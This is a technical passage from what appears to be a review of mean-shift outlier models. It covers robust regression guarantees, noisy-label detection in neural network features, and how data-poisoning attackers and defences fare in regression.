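The condition is also necessary. If some n − 2t rows lack full column rank, there is a direction v ≠ 0 with x_i'v = 0 in all of them. An adversary can add x_i'v to t of the other 2t labels. The true β then explains the data with at most t errors, and so does β + v, which blames the other t labels. No method can tell which is right. (Zhang and colleagues use the same fact, that rival explanations differ by Xv, in their analysis of which labels to verify.)

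If any p rows of X are linearly independent, as they are for Gaussian inputs, the condition simplifies to n − 2t ≥ p. With 1,000 ratings and 15 features, it allows 492 errors, or 49.2%, about twice the share at which an adversary who sees the inputs can make least absolute deviations fail. In the ten-point example it allows five errors, no matter how far out the corrupted point lies.

The limit is much lower when a feature is rare. If only m films have a non-zero value for some feature, the condition requires t to be less than m/2.

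This result guarantees that the right explanation is unique but gives no practical way to find it. Testing every set of ten suspect cases among 75 would require about 829 billion fits.

Without noise, a better search is to draw p observations at random, fit them exactly, and check whether at least n − t labels match the fit exactly. The search ends as soon as a draw contains only clean points. In a large data set with 45% of the labels corrupted, that takes about 8,000 draws on average with 15 features and more than 10^23 with 90. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from the number of features, which is consistent with She and Owen's warning about robust starting fits.

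### Trimmed squares

With noise, even the true line misses the clean labels slightly, so the analyst has to fix the number of errors, q, and minimise the squared error that remains. Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of the n − q smallest squared residuals. *Simultaneous Feature Selection and Outlier Detection with Optimality Guarantees* (Insolia, Kenney and colleagues, 2020) shows that this gives the same β as the mean-shift model with at most q non-zero error terms, even when β must be sparse. The two are equivalent because an error term can cancel its own residual completely, so the best use of q terms is to cancel the q largest residuals.

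The usual guarantee for trimmed squares is a breakdown point of (q + 1)/n, which means that up to q corrupted points can't push the estimate of β arbitrarily far. But as Insolia and colleagues point out, this doesn't rule out large finite errors.

It also doesn't mean that the method finds the corrupted points. In the simulation with 200 outliers, She and Owen's implementation of least trimmed squares missed all of them. Those outliers had predictors far from the clean points, but their responses were only 5σ too high. Tilting the regression fit enough to match all 200 changes the fitted value at a typical clean point by about 1.5σ.

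Insolia and colleagues also give conditions for recovering T itself when q equals the true number of errors. They compare the true set of errors and features with every alternative that has no more errors and no more features. For each alternative, they take the squared distance between its fitted labels and the true noise-free labels, which include the corruptions, and divide it by the number of true errors and features that the alternative omits. If this ratio exceeds 36σ² log n for every alternative, and there are no more features than observations, the probability of finding both T and the relevant features tends to 1. They show that a separation of the same order, with a different constant, is also necessary.

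With well-spread inputs and many observations per feature, this requires errors of at least about 6σ√(log n), or 15.8σ for 1,000 observations. The ideal floor with 50 corrupted points was 6.5σ, so the constant 6 is probably larger than necessary. The theorem's main advantage over the lasso results is that it has no incoherence condition.

Leverage still matters, however, because it brings rivals closer to the truth. Put the corrupted point of the ten-point example at a = 1,000, with an error of 24 and noise of standard deviation 1. A line with slope 0.024 now fits the corrupted label and hardly differs from the true line at the clean points. With q = 1, trimmed squares will usually discard whichever clean point has the most noise. (A finite-sample bound in the same paper measures the separation of the errors as if β were known. Taken literally, it would almost guarantee success here, so it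 can't hold for points with such high leverage.)

### Proving that a solution is the best one

Trimmed squares is a combinatorial problem, and most software only approximates the solution. Insolia and colleagues solve it exactly by mixed-integer programming. Each observation gets a yes-or-no variable z_i, and the constraint |γ_i| ≤ M z_i keeps its error term at zero unless z_i is 1. At most q of the z_i can be 1. A second set of yes-or-no variables selects the features.

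The solver works by branch and bound. It fixes some of the yes-or-no variables and lets the rest take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the objective. If that bound is worse than the best solution found so far, the solver abandons the branch. Once no branches remain, it has proved that its solution is optimal.

An M that is too small excludes the true errors, while one that is too large weakens the bounds and slows the search. The researchers set M using several preliminary fits, at least one of which should be near the optimum.

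The experiments used 50 to 150 observations with 50 or 200 features, of which five were relevant. One observation in ten had a shifted label and shifted inputs, and every method was given the true number of outliers. With 100 observations, both the integer program and sparse least trimmed squares, a much faster approximate method, made practically no mistakes about which points were corrupted. With 50 features, however, the approximate method wrongly included 66% of the irrelevant features, while the integer program included practically none.

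The exact search took 41 seconds on average in that setting, compared with 2 seconds for the approximate method. With 150 observations and 200 features, the exact search averaged 946, but the paper gives the unit as seconds where it describes its measurements and as minutes where it discusses the results.

### Faster methods that set points aside

TORRENT, which Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, introduced, looks for a trimmed-squares solution by alternation:

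1. Fit least squares to all the points.
2. Set aside the q points with the largest residuals.
3. Refit to the others, recompute all the residuals, and return to step 2 until the fit stops changing.

(TRIM, a defence against data poisoning, alternates in the same way.)

Without noise, TORRENT provably converges to the exact β if q is at least t and no group of q points carries too much weight. Specifically, the largest eigenvalue of X_S'X_S over all groups S of q points, multiplied by 1 + √2, must be less than the smallest eigenvalue over all groups of n − q points. This guarantee holds even if the adversary sees everything before choosing the errors.

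For Gaussian inputs, the guarantee covers q up to 1/65 of the points, or about 1.5%. Dwork and colleagues had already proved the 23.9% limit for least absolute deviations, an l1 method, against the same adversary. The paper nevertheless presents resistance to this adversary as an advantage over l1 methods, saying that their guarantees hold only for errors chosen without seeing the inputs.

An exact β again identifies T. With noisy labels, the theorem bounds the error in β only by a multiple of the noise level, no matter how much data there is, and gives no guarantee about T. TORRENT always sets aside q points, so some of them must be clean whenever q is greater than t.

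Even so, setting q above the true number of errors can work better. In the 75-point example with q = 10, TORRENT first sets aside the four distant clean points and six of the corrupted ones. The other four corrupted points keep the fitted slope at 0.87, so the same ten points have the largest residuals again and the algorithm stops. With q = 14, it sets aside all the distant points and finds the true slope in the next fit. A larger q makes β easier to find, but the analyst then needs a separate cutoff to decide which of the set-aside points are corrupted.

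*Consistent Robust Regression*, by Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, introduces CRR. This method uses the same iteration as She and Owen's hard thresholding, but keeps a fixed number of the largest error terms instead of all those above a threshold. Its theorem requires keeping at least 2t terms, so at least half of the flagged points are clean, but the error in β shrinks to zero as the data set grows, at a rate close to the best possible, σ√(p/n).

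This guarantee holds only when the inputs are Gaussian, the errors are chosen without seeing the inputs or the noise, and at most one label in 20,000 is corrupted. The researchers say they chose a simple proof over sharp constants, and CRR handled far more corruption in their experiments. With 1,000 features, it was up to five times faster than TORRENT and up to twenty times faster than the extended lasso. It also identified the corrupted points more accurately with each iteration, but the paper has no theorem about that.

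A consistent estimate β̂ of β makes T fairly easy to find. The residual of point i is γ_i + ε_i − x_i'(β̂ − β). If the last term is negligible at every point, the analyst can apply a cutoff such as σ√(2 log n) as if β were known, and the ideal floor on the error size applies. For CRR with Gaussian inputs, the term is negligible when n is large compared with p², apart from logarithmic factors. TORRENT's bound for noisy labels is too weak to show this, because it allows the term to be as large as the noise or larger.

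All these algorithms can get stuck, as TORRENT does in the 75-point example. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* addresses this by adjusting the threshold as the algorithm runs and using randomness to escape bad solutions. Its guarantee again covers only β.

### A comparison in which the lasso does well

Zhang and colleagues found the l1 method competitive with robust alternatives, which may be surprising given the results on the 1984 data. They generated 2,000 observations with 15 standard Gaussian features and noise of 0.1, and corrupted 200 labels. They ran each method over a range of thresholds or penalties and plotted precision (the share of flagged points that are corrupted) against recall (the share of corrupted points that are flagged).

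In the first test, the errors had random signs and sizes between 2.9 and 12.9. Ordinary least squares and a fast version of least trimmed squares both separated the two groups perfectly. Sparse outlier regression, the extended lasso and She and Owen's method did slightly worse.

This test was too easy to show much about robustness. The errors mostly cancel in the least squares fit, so the residuals of the clean points have a standard deviation of about 0.25, less than a tenth of the smallest error. Looking for large residuals would have been enough to find the corrupted labels.

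In the second, harder test, the researchers drew a false coefficient vector β' at random and moved each corrupted label by x_i'(β' − β), so that the 200 corrupted labels followed another hyperplane. The least squares estimate moved about a tenth of the way towards β', which gave the clean points residuals of about 2.2 and hid many of the smaller errors. Least squares did somewhat worse than the other methods. Sparse outlier regression, the extended lasso and least trimmed squares performed about equally well, and slightly better than She and Owen's method.

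The lasso succeeds here and fails on the 1984 data because the inputs differ. The share of corrupted points is similar, at 10% here and 13% in the 1984 data. With 2,000 Gaussian points and 200 errors at random positions, α is about 0.34 at a typical clean point and about 0.55 at the one with the longest input vector, both well below 1. In the 1984 data, which has 75 points, α is 1.88.

The 75-point example also violates the condition that d'Orsi and colleagues place on the inputs for Huber's method, because 14 of the points account for 96% of the sum of squared inputs.

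Neither test included planted leverage points, so they provide no evidence about the cases where hard thresholding should have an advantage. They do suggest that hard thresholding has no advantage when the inputs are well spread. In that case, the l1 method is easier to use because it doesn't need a good starting fit.

### Mean shifts in time series

*Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) extends the hard-thresholding version beyond ordinary regression. Its method, ROAMS, handles data such as the recorded positions of a tracked animal. The model assumes that each true position depends on earlier ones and is observed only with noise. ROAMS adds a shift to each observation and penalises every non-zero shift by λ²/2, whatever its size. It alternates between fitting the model and flagging observations far from their predicted positions, and treats flagged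 observations as missing in the next fit.

The researchers simulated tracks of 100 to 1,000 time points and corrupted 10% of the points in each. ROAMS found nearly all of the false positions when they formed a distant cluster, and between 90% and 100% when each was 5 units from the correct position. When the shifts were a mixture of 3, 5 and 7 units, ROAMS found only about 40% of the 3-unit shifts in tracks of 1,000 time points, although 3 units is almost five standard deviations of the observation noise.

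With more data, detection of these moderate shifts got worse, but fewer clean points were flagged. This is expected when BIC is used to choose the penalty, because the term BIC adds for each flagged point grows with log n.

Time series also allow a kind of swamping that ordinary regression doesn't have. When a filter rejects a new observation, it doesn't update its estimate of the current position. The next correct observation may then be too far from that estimate, so the filter rejects it too, and one false flag can lead to a series of them. For new data, the researchers therefore double the filter's uncertainty about the current state after each rejection, so that it accepts correct observations again sooner. But a long run of false positions can then eventually be accepted as correct, and the filter may reject the true ones.

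## Does the method find wrong labels in the features of a neural network?

The mean-shift model needs numerical labels that depend linearly on the inputs. Photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" don't fit it directly, but a trained image classifier turns each image into a vector of features, and its last layer is linear in those features. Training pushes the output towards 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so labels coded as 1s and 0s are approximately linear in the features. *Scalable Penalized Regression for Noise Detection in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Sun and Fu, 2022) uses these features as the inputs of a sparse outlier regression, a method it calls SPR.

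SPR represents each image's label as a row of c numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. It also gives each image a row of c error terms. If someone labels an image of a cat as a dog, the image's true error row has 1 under "dog", −1 under "cat" and 0 elsewhere. SPR flags an image if any of its estimated error terms is non-zero.

SPR starts with a penalty λ so high that it flags no images, then lowers λ step by step and ranks the images by when their error terms first become non-zero. It flags the first half of this ranking on every data set, so it doesn't need to choose a single value of λ.

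On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the lasso for γ has a 50,000 × 50,000 design matrix. SPR therefore splits the data into pieces with ten images from each of ten classes, and solves the pieces in parallel. This cuts the time per pass through the data from about six hours to 54 seconds.

Selection alternates with training:

1. Train the network for one pass on the images that are not flagged.
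2. Compute the features of all the images with the updated network.
3. Run SPR on each piece to get a new flagged set, and return to step 1.

The hope is that better features lead to better flags, which in turn improve the features. In the full version, the network also trains on composites of flagged and unflagged images, made with a technique called CutMix.

### The three conditions for class labels

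SPR's recovery theorem is the lasso theorem applied to each class separately. Its "restricted eigenvalue" condition requires P_TT to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. Its "irrepresentability" condition is α < 1. Its "large error" condition is the minimum-error condition, but uses the actual signs of the errors instead of the worst-case signs. The first two conditions give subset recovery and all three give exact recovery, with probability at least 1 − 2/(cn) in both cases.

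In an idealised case, all images of a class have the same feature vector, and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular. Then α is the largest ratio, in any class, of wrong labels to right ones among the images that truly belong to that class. So α < 1 requires most labels in every class to be right, which is the same requirement as in the intercept model.

The next table calculates this for ten classes. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other nine classes, and asymmetric noise assigns them all to one similar class. The last two columns show the residual under the labelled class before SPR flags anything.

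| Noise | α | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 40% asymmetric | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% symmetric | 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Even at 80% noise, a threshold between 0.80 and 0.91 flags all the wrong labels and no correct ones, although α is 4. A wrong label causes two errors, and SPR needs to detect only one of them. The true class is still the most common label in each group, so the wrong labels come first in the ranking. But the gap is narrow, and real features would make it less distinct.

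The minimum-error condition is hard to meet here because every error has size 1, so the noise must be small enough to bring the required minimum below 1. For a piece of 100 images with ideal features and exactly 40% wrong labels in each class, the theorem's formulas require the noise to have a standard deviation below about 0.03. Few networks would predict one-hot labels that closely.

Nobody can check these conditions without knowing which labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that the eigenvalue condition mostly holds if most labels are right. They call the need for irrepresentability SPR's major limitation.

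In a follow-up, *Knockoffs-SPR*, Wang, Fu and Sun (2023) measured the irrepresentability values on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels they had added themselves. The values were small at 40% noise of either kind and much larger at 80% symmetric noise, as the idealised case predicts. However, they plotted the median over the clean images in each piece, while the condition concerns the maximum. The condition is also hard to satisfy because each piece has only ten images per class. At 40% symmetric noise, wrong labels equal or outnumber right ones by chance in about a quarter of the classes in a piece.

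### Flagging half the data

SPR always flags half the images, so exact recovery is impossible unless exactly half the labels are wrong. In the first paper's test on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, 93.9% of the labels that SPR kept were right. SPR therefore flagged about 18,500 of the 20,000 wrong labels, but it also flagged about 6,500 right ones, so roughly a quarter of its flags were false.

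In ANIMAL10, one of the real data sets, only about 8% of the labels are wrong. At least 84% of the method's flags on this data set must have been false. Yet the network reached 86.8% test accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the best competitor. Good test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise points the same way. Ordinary training gave 65.5% accuracy, and removing the images flagged by SPR raised it to 80.4%. CutMix on all the images, without any detection, gave 87.0%, and the full method 91.0%. (The paper's main table lists 81.8% for ordinary training at this noise level, a figure taken from another paper.)

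### A bound on the wrong labels that remain

Because an analyst doesn't know whether the conditions for exact recovery hold or how many labels are wrong, Knockoffs-SPR is designed to limit the expected share of wrong labels among those it keeps. The kept labels are the ones that matter for training a network. SLOPE instead limits the share of clean points among those it flags.

Knockoffs-SPR compares each label with a substitute. It splits the data in two, estimates β on one half after cleaning it with SPR, and applies that β to the other half. With β fixed, the observations no longer affect each other, and the λ at which an image would be flagged is the size of its residual. The method then replaces each label with a different class and computes the residual again.

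A right label should usually fit better than its substitute, while a wrong label with a wrong substitute should do so only about half the time. The number of labels that fit worse than their substitutes is therefore an estimate of the number of wrong labels that fit better. If, among the labels with residuals below some cutoff, 1,000 fit better than their substitutes and 19 fit worse, we would expect about 19 of the 1,000 to be wrong. The method adds one to the number that fit worse for safety, which gives a ratio of 20/1,000, or 2%. It chooses the largest cutoff at which this ratio is at most q, and keeps the labels below the cutoff that fit better than their substitutes.

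The theorem guarantees that the expected share of wrong labels is at most q if the ratio is at most q(c − 2)/(2c), which is 0.4q for ten classes. The printed algorithm omits this factor, so for ten classes its 2% threshold would guarantee only that the expected share is at most 5%. The algorithm also starts at q = 2% and raises q until it can keep some labels, but the theorem assumes that q is fixed in advance.

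The proof assumes that a wrong label and a wrong substitute have equal chances of fitting better. This fails if the network has already learned the wrong label, because that label will then beat almost any random substitute. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem, and in practice they use the network's most confident alternative as the substitute. These are their results on CIFAR-10, as the percentage of kept labels that were wrong. The value of q that the algorithm reached is in brackets:

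| Noise | SPR | Random substitutes | Most confident substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric | 0.8 | 23.0 (4.3) | 1.3 (5.6) |
| 40% asymmetric | 2.2 | 16.9 (4.2) | 2.8 (4.5) |
| 80% symmetric | 60.5 | 49.8 (9.5) | 26.7 (19.5) |

With random substitutes, the version that the proof covers, the share of wrong labels was four to five times q, well above the bound even after correcting for the missing factor. The version with confident substitutes did much better, but the proof doesn't apply to it. At 80% noise, its share of wrong labels was still above q, but by less than one standard deviation of q across pieces.

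SPR had to keep half the labels when only 20% were right, so at least 60% of those it kept were bound to be wrong. The actual figure was 60.5%, which means SPR kept nearly all the right labels. Its ranking was excellent, as the idealised case suggests, and the cutoff caused almost all of the errors.

The higher the predicted score of a class, the closer its one-hot label is to the prediction. So if the network and the regression rank the classes alike, a label is closer to the prediction than its substitute, the most confident other class, only if it is the class with the highest predicted score. Knockoffs-SPR then keeps the labels that match the model's own prediction and have small residuals.

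### Test accuracy by type of noise

The second paper changed the training procedure as well as the selection, and reran SPR with the new procedure. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Noise | Ordinary training | SPR, 2022 | SPR, 2023 | Knockoffs-SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 85.7 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 95.4 |
| 40% symmetric | 81.8 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| 60% symmetric | 73.7 | 82.7 | 91.6 | 93.3 |
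| 80% symmetric | 42.0 | 64.1 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| 20% asymmetric | 88.0 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 95.1 |
| 30% asymmetric | 86.4 | 91.3 | 90.3 | 94.5 |
| 40% asymmetric | 84.9 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.6 |

In the 2023 runs, SPR did better with 40% wrong labels than with 20%, for both kinds of noise. When 20% of the labels are wrong, flagging half the data discards at least 15,000 correct labels.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SPR beat Knockoffs-SPR at 80% symmetric noise, with 38.1% accuracy against 30.5%. SPR kept about 94% of the correct labels, and Knockoffs-SPR kept about 81%. Most of the labels that each method kept were wrong, about 62% for SPR and 55% for Knockoffs-SPR, so the bound gave little protection.

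More recent comparisons don't show how SPR ranks today. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let every method flag as many images as there are wrong labels and count the wrong labels missed. This tests detection directly, without the effects of CutMix or other training tricks. But they exclude methods that need specialised training, which rules out SPR's alternating procedure.

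No method was best throughout Pickler and colleagues' benchmark. The most reliable one averages the network's predicted probabilities over all the training passes, then compares the average for the labelled class with the highest average among the other classes. Knockoffs-SPR makes much the same comparison when it uses confident substitutes. Pickler and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in predicting each label with a model that hadn't trained on it, and they recommend against doing so for most methods.

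### Features that have learned the wrong labels

SPR's theorem assumes that the features are fixed and that the noise is independent of them. In practice, the network learned its features from the same labels that SPR is supposed to check. If the network memorises the wrong label "dog" for a picture of a cat, it can do so by moving the picture's features in among those of the dogs. The wrong label then fits the linear model perfectly, and no regression on those features can detect it.

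Networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise exceptions, so there is a period when wrong labels can be detected. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses this in a simplified network. As the network learns what the classes look like, its predictions match fewer of the wrong labels. They then match more of them, until the network fits every wrong label.

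SPR declined similarly with 40% asymmetric noise. The share of correct labels among those it kept rose at first, then fell to 93.5% by the end of training, and test accuracy fell with it. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping training early in such cases. Asymmetric noise is presumably easier to learn because the wrong labels follow a pattern. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) reports that an earlier selection method, Jo-SRC, also got worse at picking out clean images late in training, especially at 80% symmetric noise.

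One remedy is to learn the initial features without labels. Knockoffs-SPR first trains its network on the images alone, using a method called SimSiam. Without this step, test accuracy fell from 84.3% to 24.3% at 80% symmetric noise, but by only one or two percentage points at 40% noise. Part of the gain may come from better training in general, but the contrast suggests that the initial features matter most when most labels are wrong. Later passes still update the features using the labels that the method keeps.

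The linear model is only approximate even without memorisation, because a classifier passes its linear output through a further function, the softmax, to get probabilities. SPR adds a penalty during training that makes the linear output itself closer to one-hot. How images are grouped into pieces matters too, and the two papers give opposite advice. SPR puts the most dissimilar classes together, to make wrong labels stand out, while Knockoffs-SPR groups the most similar ones, so that it compares classes that are easy to confuse. (CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so it can't test this choice.)

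### Error terms inside the training

*Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adds the error terms to the network's output and trains them together with the network, instead of running a regression on the features. An ordinary l1 loss wouldn't help, because a large network can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, with zero error. The outcome therefore has to depend on whether the network or the error term fits a wrong label first.

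Their method, SOP, writes each error term as u² − v² and starts u and v very close to zero. The gradient for u is proportional to u, so u grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the label's current residual. If the network soon fits the label, the residual vanishes before u has grown noticeably, but if the network keeps failing to fit it, u eventually grows large enough to account for the error.

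For a linear model, they show that this training leads, in the limit of a tiny starting value, to the solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² + λ‖s‖₁ subject to y = Jθ + s,

where θ contains the parameters, s the error terms, and J the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. The starting value and the learning rate for u and v determine λ. An error term becomes active only when the residual, added up over the whole of training, reaches λ. This is soft-thresholding again, with an accumulated residual in place of the current one. For a large λ, the problem approaches the least absolute deviations method from the section on noise-free labels.

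SOP's theorem guarantees exact recovery if

t²r < N/(4μ),

where t is the number of wrong labels, N the number of observations, r the rank of J, and μ a measure of how unevenly the observations determine the fit. Since μr/N is the largest leverage, h_max, the condition simplifies to

t < 1/(2√h_max).

The largest leverage is at least r/N, so with 50,000 observations and a rank of only 10, the theorem allows at most 35 wrong labels, or 0.07%. In the experiments, 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. The theorem's condition is also far stricter than necessary. In the ten-point example, it covers the corrupted point only up to a = 1.8, while least absolute deviations works up to a = 10.

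A low rank also removes the problem that SOP is meant to solve. Liu and colleagues note that their linear model can't fit arbitrary wrong labels, whereas a deep network can. The theorem supports using sparse error terms but doesn't explain why those terms, rather than the network, fit the wrong labels.

In practice, SOP seems to find wrong labels. With 20% and 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the network's training accuracy levelled off near 80% and 60%, as expected if the network fits only the correct labels. At 40% noise, test accuracy was 90.1% with SOP and 82.7% with ordinary training, while training took about an hour with SOP and 0.9 hours without it. At 80% noise, SOP's test accuracy was 68.3%, below the 73.9% of a competing method, ELR.

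On Clothing1M, a large set of shopping photographs with real labelling errors, SOP reached 73.5% accuracy and the next best method in the comparison reached 73.2%. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) leaves out this benchmark because its test set also contains wrong labels, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points is weak evidence that SOP is better.

### One noise level per observation

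*Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives each observation its own noise variance instead of an error term. A large estimated variance marks a label as unreliable and reduces its weight in the fit. The method estimates these variances, along with similar parameters that switch off irrelevant features, by maximising the probability of the observed labels averaged over all possible coefficients.

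They tested both tasks on simulated data with 500 observations and 50 features, adding extra noise to a small share of the observations. Identifying the noisy observations was noticeably harder than identifying the relevant features. This may be because all 500 labels provide information about each coefficient, but only one provides direct information about each observation's noise variance. An observation with a high noise variance can also have a small error by chance, which makes it indistinguishable from a clean one.

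High leverage is a problem here too. The estimated variance settles at r_i²/(1 − h_i), where r_i is the residual and h_i the leverage in the weighted fit. The squared error when predicting the label from the other observations is r_i²/(1 − h_i)². At a leverage of 0.9, the estimated variance is ten times the squared residual, and the squared prediction error is a hundred times the squared residual. Timans and colleagues therefore warn that the method may give high-leverage outliers too much weight.

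The researchers tested the method on neural network features that had not been trained on the wrong labels. They took 384 features per image from DINO-2, a network already trained on a vast image collection, and left them unchanged. They then fitted a linear model to these features to estimate the number of people in each of 716 photographs of crowds. They corrupted 20% of the labels, all on crowded scenes, and removed images in order of estimated variance, starting with the largest. The first images removed almost all had corrupted labels, and removing them kept the prediction error stable, while removing images at random increased it. The gain in accuracy was modest, perhaps because the features made the task easy enough that the wrong labels did little harm. The update formulas require a model that is linear in its weights, so they don't cover a network that is still learning its features.

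## Does the method detect deliberate data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns, as with Company A's hired raters. The recovery theorems hold for fixed inputs, errors and noise, so an attacker who knows all of these gains nothing as long as α is below 1. The method's success depends on which parts of the data the attacker can change. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between attackers who control only the labels, only the inputs, or both.

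### Changing only the labels

The theorems were designed to cover this attacker. If α is below 1 and the threshold is high enough relative to the noise, the method finds every error above the detection floor and flags no clean label. An attacker who understands this will make many errors, each below that floor.

In the intercept model with 1,000 ratings and noise of standard deviation σ, the threshold is 3.7σ, about the size of the largest noise term among 950 clean ratings. If the attacker sets the other 50 ratings so that each residual is just under the threshold, the method flags none of them and the estimated average rises by 0.19σ. That shift is small compared with the noise in a single rating, but it is six times the standard error of the average.

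More data doesn't help. With a million ratings and the same share corrupted, the threshold rises to 5.2σ and the shift to 0.28σ, even though the standard error falls to 0.001σ.

Enormous errors would have moved the estimate by the same 0.19σ, because a flagged point's influence is capped at k. But A can drop the flagged points and refit, which removes the effect of the enormous errors but not the hidden ones.

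When the model has slopes, the attacker can also choose labels that have more influence on the fit. If one feature is standard Gaussian and the attacker corrupts the labels of the 5% of points with the largest values of that feature, the same kind of hidden error moves its coefficient by about 0.6σ.

### Changing the inputs too

Suppose the true input is x_i but the attacker records x_i + d_i and leaves the label alone. Then

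y_i = x_i'β + ε_i = (x_i + d_i)'β − d_i'β + ε_i.

If an attacker changes the inputs of row i by d_i, the mean-shift model still holds for the recorded inputs, with γ_i = −d_i'β. It also holds for a row the attacker invents, since any label equals x_i'β plus some error. Corrupted inputs therefore need no new model, but leverage and α depend on the recorded inputs, and the attacker now chooses some of those.

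An attacker can defeat the method by altering a single row. If the true slope in the ten-point example is 3, the clean labels are 3 and −3. An eleventh observation has a true input of x = 1 and the correct label 3, but the attacker records its input as 21. Its error term is then −60, and α is 2.1. With k = 1, the fitted slope is 0.17, and the method flags all ten clean observations but misses the altered one.

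In larger data sets, a single row has to be more extreme to push α above 1. With 1,500 Gaussian observations and 15 features, its input vector must be about sixty times as long as a typical one, which would be easy to spot. But the attacker could instead insert 40 rows that each copy the longest clean input vector. These rows would stay within the range of lengths in the clean data and make up only 2.6% of the full data set.

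### Screening the inputs before the regression

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, remove suspicious inputs first and run an ordinary robust regression on what is left. Their filter assumes that the clean inputs have mean zero and a known covariance matrix, which we can rescale to the identity. It works like this:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining inputs and find the direction in which they vary most.
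2. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop.
3. Otherwise remove some points at random, with higher probabilities for points that lie far out in that direction, and return to step 1.

The filter doesn't use the labels. It targets groups of rows as well as single extreme rows, because 40 copies of one long vector inflate the variance in that vector's direction. After filtering, no small group of rows accounts for much of the variance in any direction, which Huber's method requires.

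For Gaussian inputs, the error in β is then at most a constant times

σ(√(p/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n) + ε√log(1/ε)),

where ε is the share of rows that the attacker controls and τ is the probability that the bound fails. The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. With 5% of the rows corrupted it is 0.09σ, leaving out the constant. Pensia and colleagues note that it is within the factor √log(1/ε) of the best possible, so no defence can fully undo the harm from hidden errors like those above. If the covariance is known only roughly and the inputs have heavier tails, the term becomes √ε, or 0.22 for the same share.

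Pensia and colleagues promise a good estimate of β, but the points their filter removes are not necessarily the corrupted ones. In the 75-point example, a working filter would remove all fourteen distant points, four of which are clean. Corrupted points with ordinary inputs would remain in the data.

To list the corrupted points, an analyst can use the filter only to fit the line, then test every observation against it, including the removed ones. In the 75-point example, the 61 remaining points give a slope of 0, so the four distant clean points have residuals of 0 and the corrupted ones have residuals of 10. This works less well with noise, because the line is least certain where the removed points are. With the slope fitted to 61 points at x = ±1, the line's uncertainty at x = 12 is 1.5σ.

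### Errors that agree on a rival model

An attacker can also choose the false labels so that they all fit one false model β', which means γ_i = x_i'(β' − β). If α is below 1, the attacker gains nothing by this, since α already covers every combination of signs. The lasso handled such errors in the precision–recall test, where the inputs were ordinary, but the attack is far more dangerous when the attacker also chooses the inputs.

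In *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) study deliberate data poisoning in problems with more features than observations, where the aim is to find the few features that matter. They prove that one corrupted row can make every standard convex method, including the extended lasso, choose the wrong features.

The attacker picks a rival model that uses only irrelevant features. The false row has zeros for the relevant features, huge values for the rival's features, and a label equal to the rival's prediction. A model that uses only the relevant features predicts 0 for this row, so its error is enormous. The rival's errors on the genuine rows are ordinary in size, so its total loss is lower. Huber's loss caps each row's pull on the fit, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the loss still grows with the residual.

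Even an exhaustive search over all sets of rows and features can fail. Chen and colleagues take s relevant features with equal coefficients and noise as strong as the signal. The attacker's rows support a rival that swaps one relevant feature for an irrelevant one, which hardly worsens the fit to the genuine rows when s is large. Given enough data, the search picks the wrong features once the false rows number about 3/(s + 1) of the genuine ones. That is 27% for ten relevant features and 3% for a hundred. (Without noise, an exhaustive search can withstand nearly 50% when the inputs are well spread.)

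Their remedy is to score each feature separately. The method multiplies each row's label by its value of the feature, discards the products that are largest in size, and adds up the rest. It then selects the features with the largest sums. It must discard at least as many products as there are corrupted rows. With s relevant features out of p, it tolerates a share of corrupted rows of order 1/(√s log p), which is more than exhaustive search tolerates when s is very large. With 4,000 features and the unspecified constant set to 1, the advantage starts only above a thousand relevant features.

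In their simulation with 4,000 features, ten of them relevant, this method found more of the right features than the extended lasso. Discarding the rows with the most large entries beforehand barely helped the extended lasso. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) later gave an efficient method that tolerates a constant fraction of rows with corrupted inputs, labels or both. All these guarantees concern β and the relevant features, not which rows are corrupted.

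### What the poisoning defences assume and promise

Three defences come from security research, where the usual aim is a model that still predicts well.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents TRIM, a trimmed-squares method that works like TORRENT but starts from a random subset of the data. The analyst has to know how many rows are poisoned, and the clean rows must outnumber the poisoned ones.

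TRIM always stops, but it may stop at a local minimum, and its accuracy guarantee covers only the global minimum. If the ratio of poisoned to clean rows is a, the model at the global minimum has a mean squared error, on some subset containing a fraction 1 − a of the clean rows, of at most 1/(1 − a) times the error of the model trained only on clean data. For a = 0.2, the factor is 1.25.

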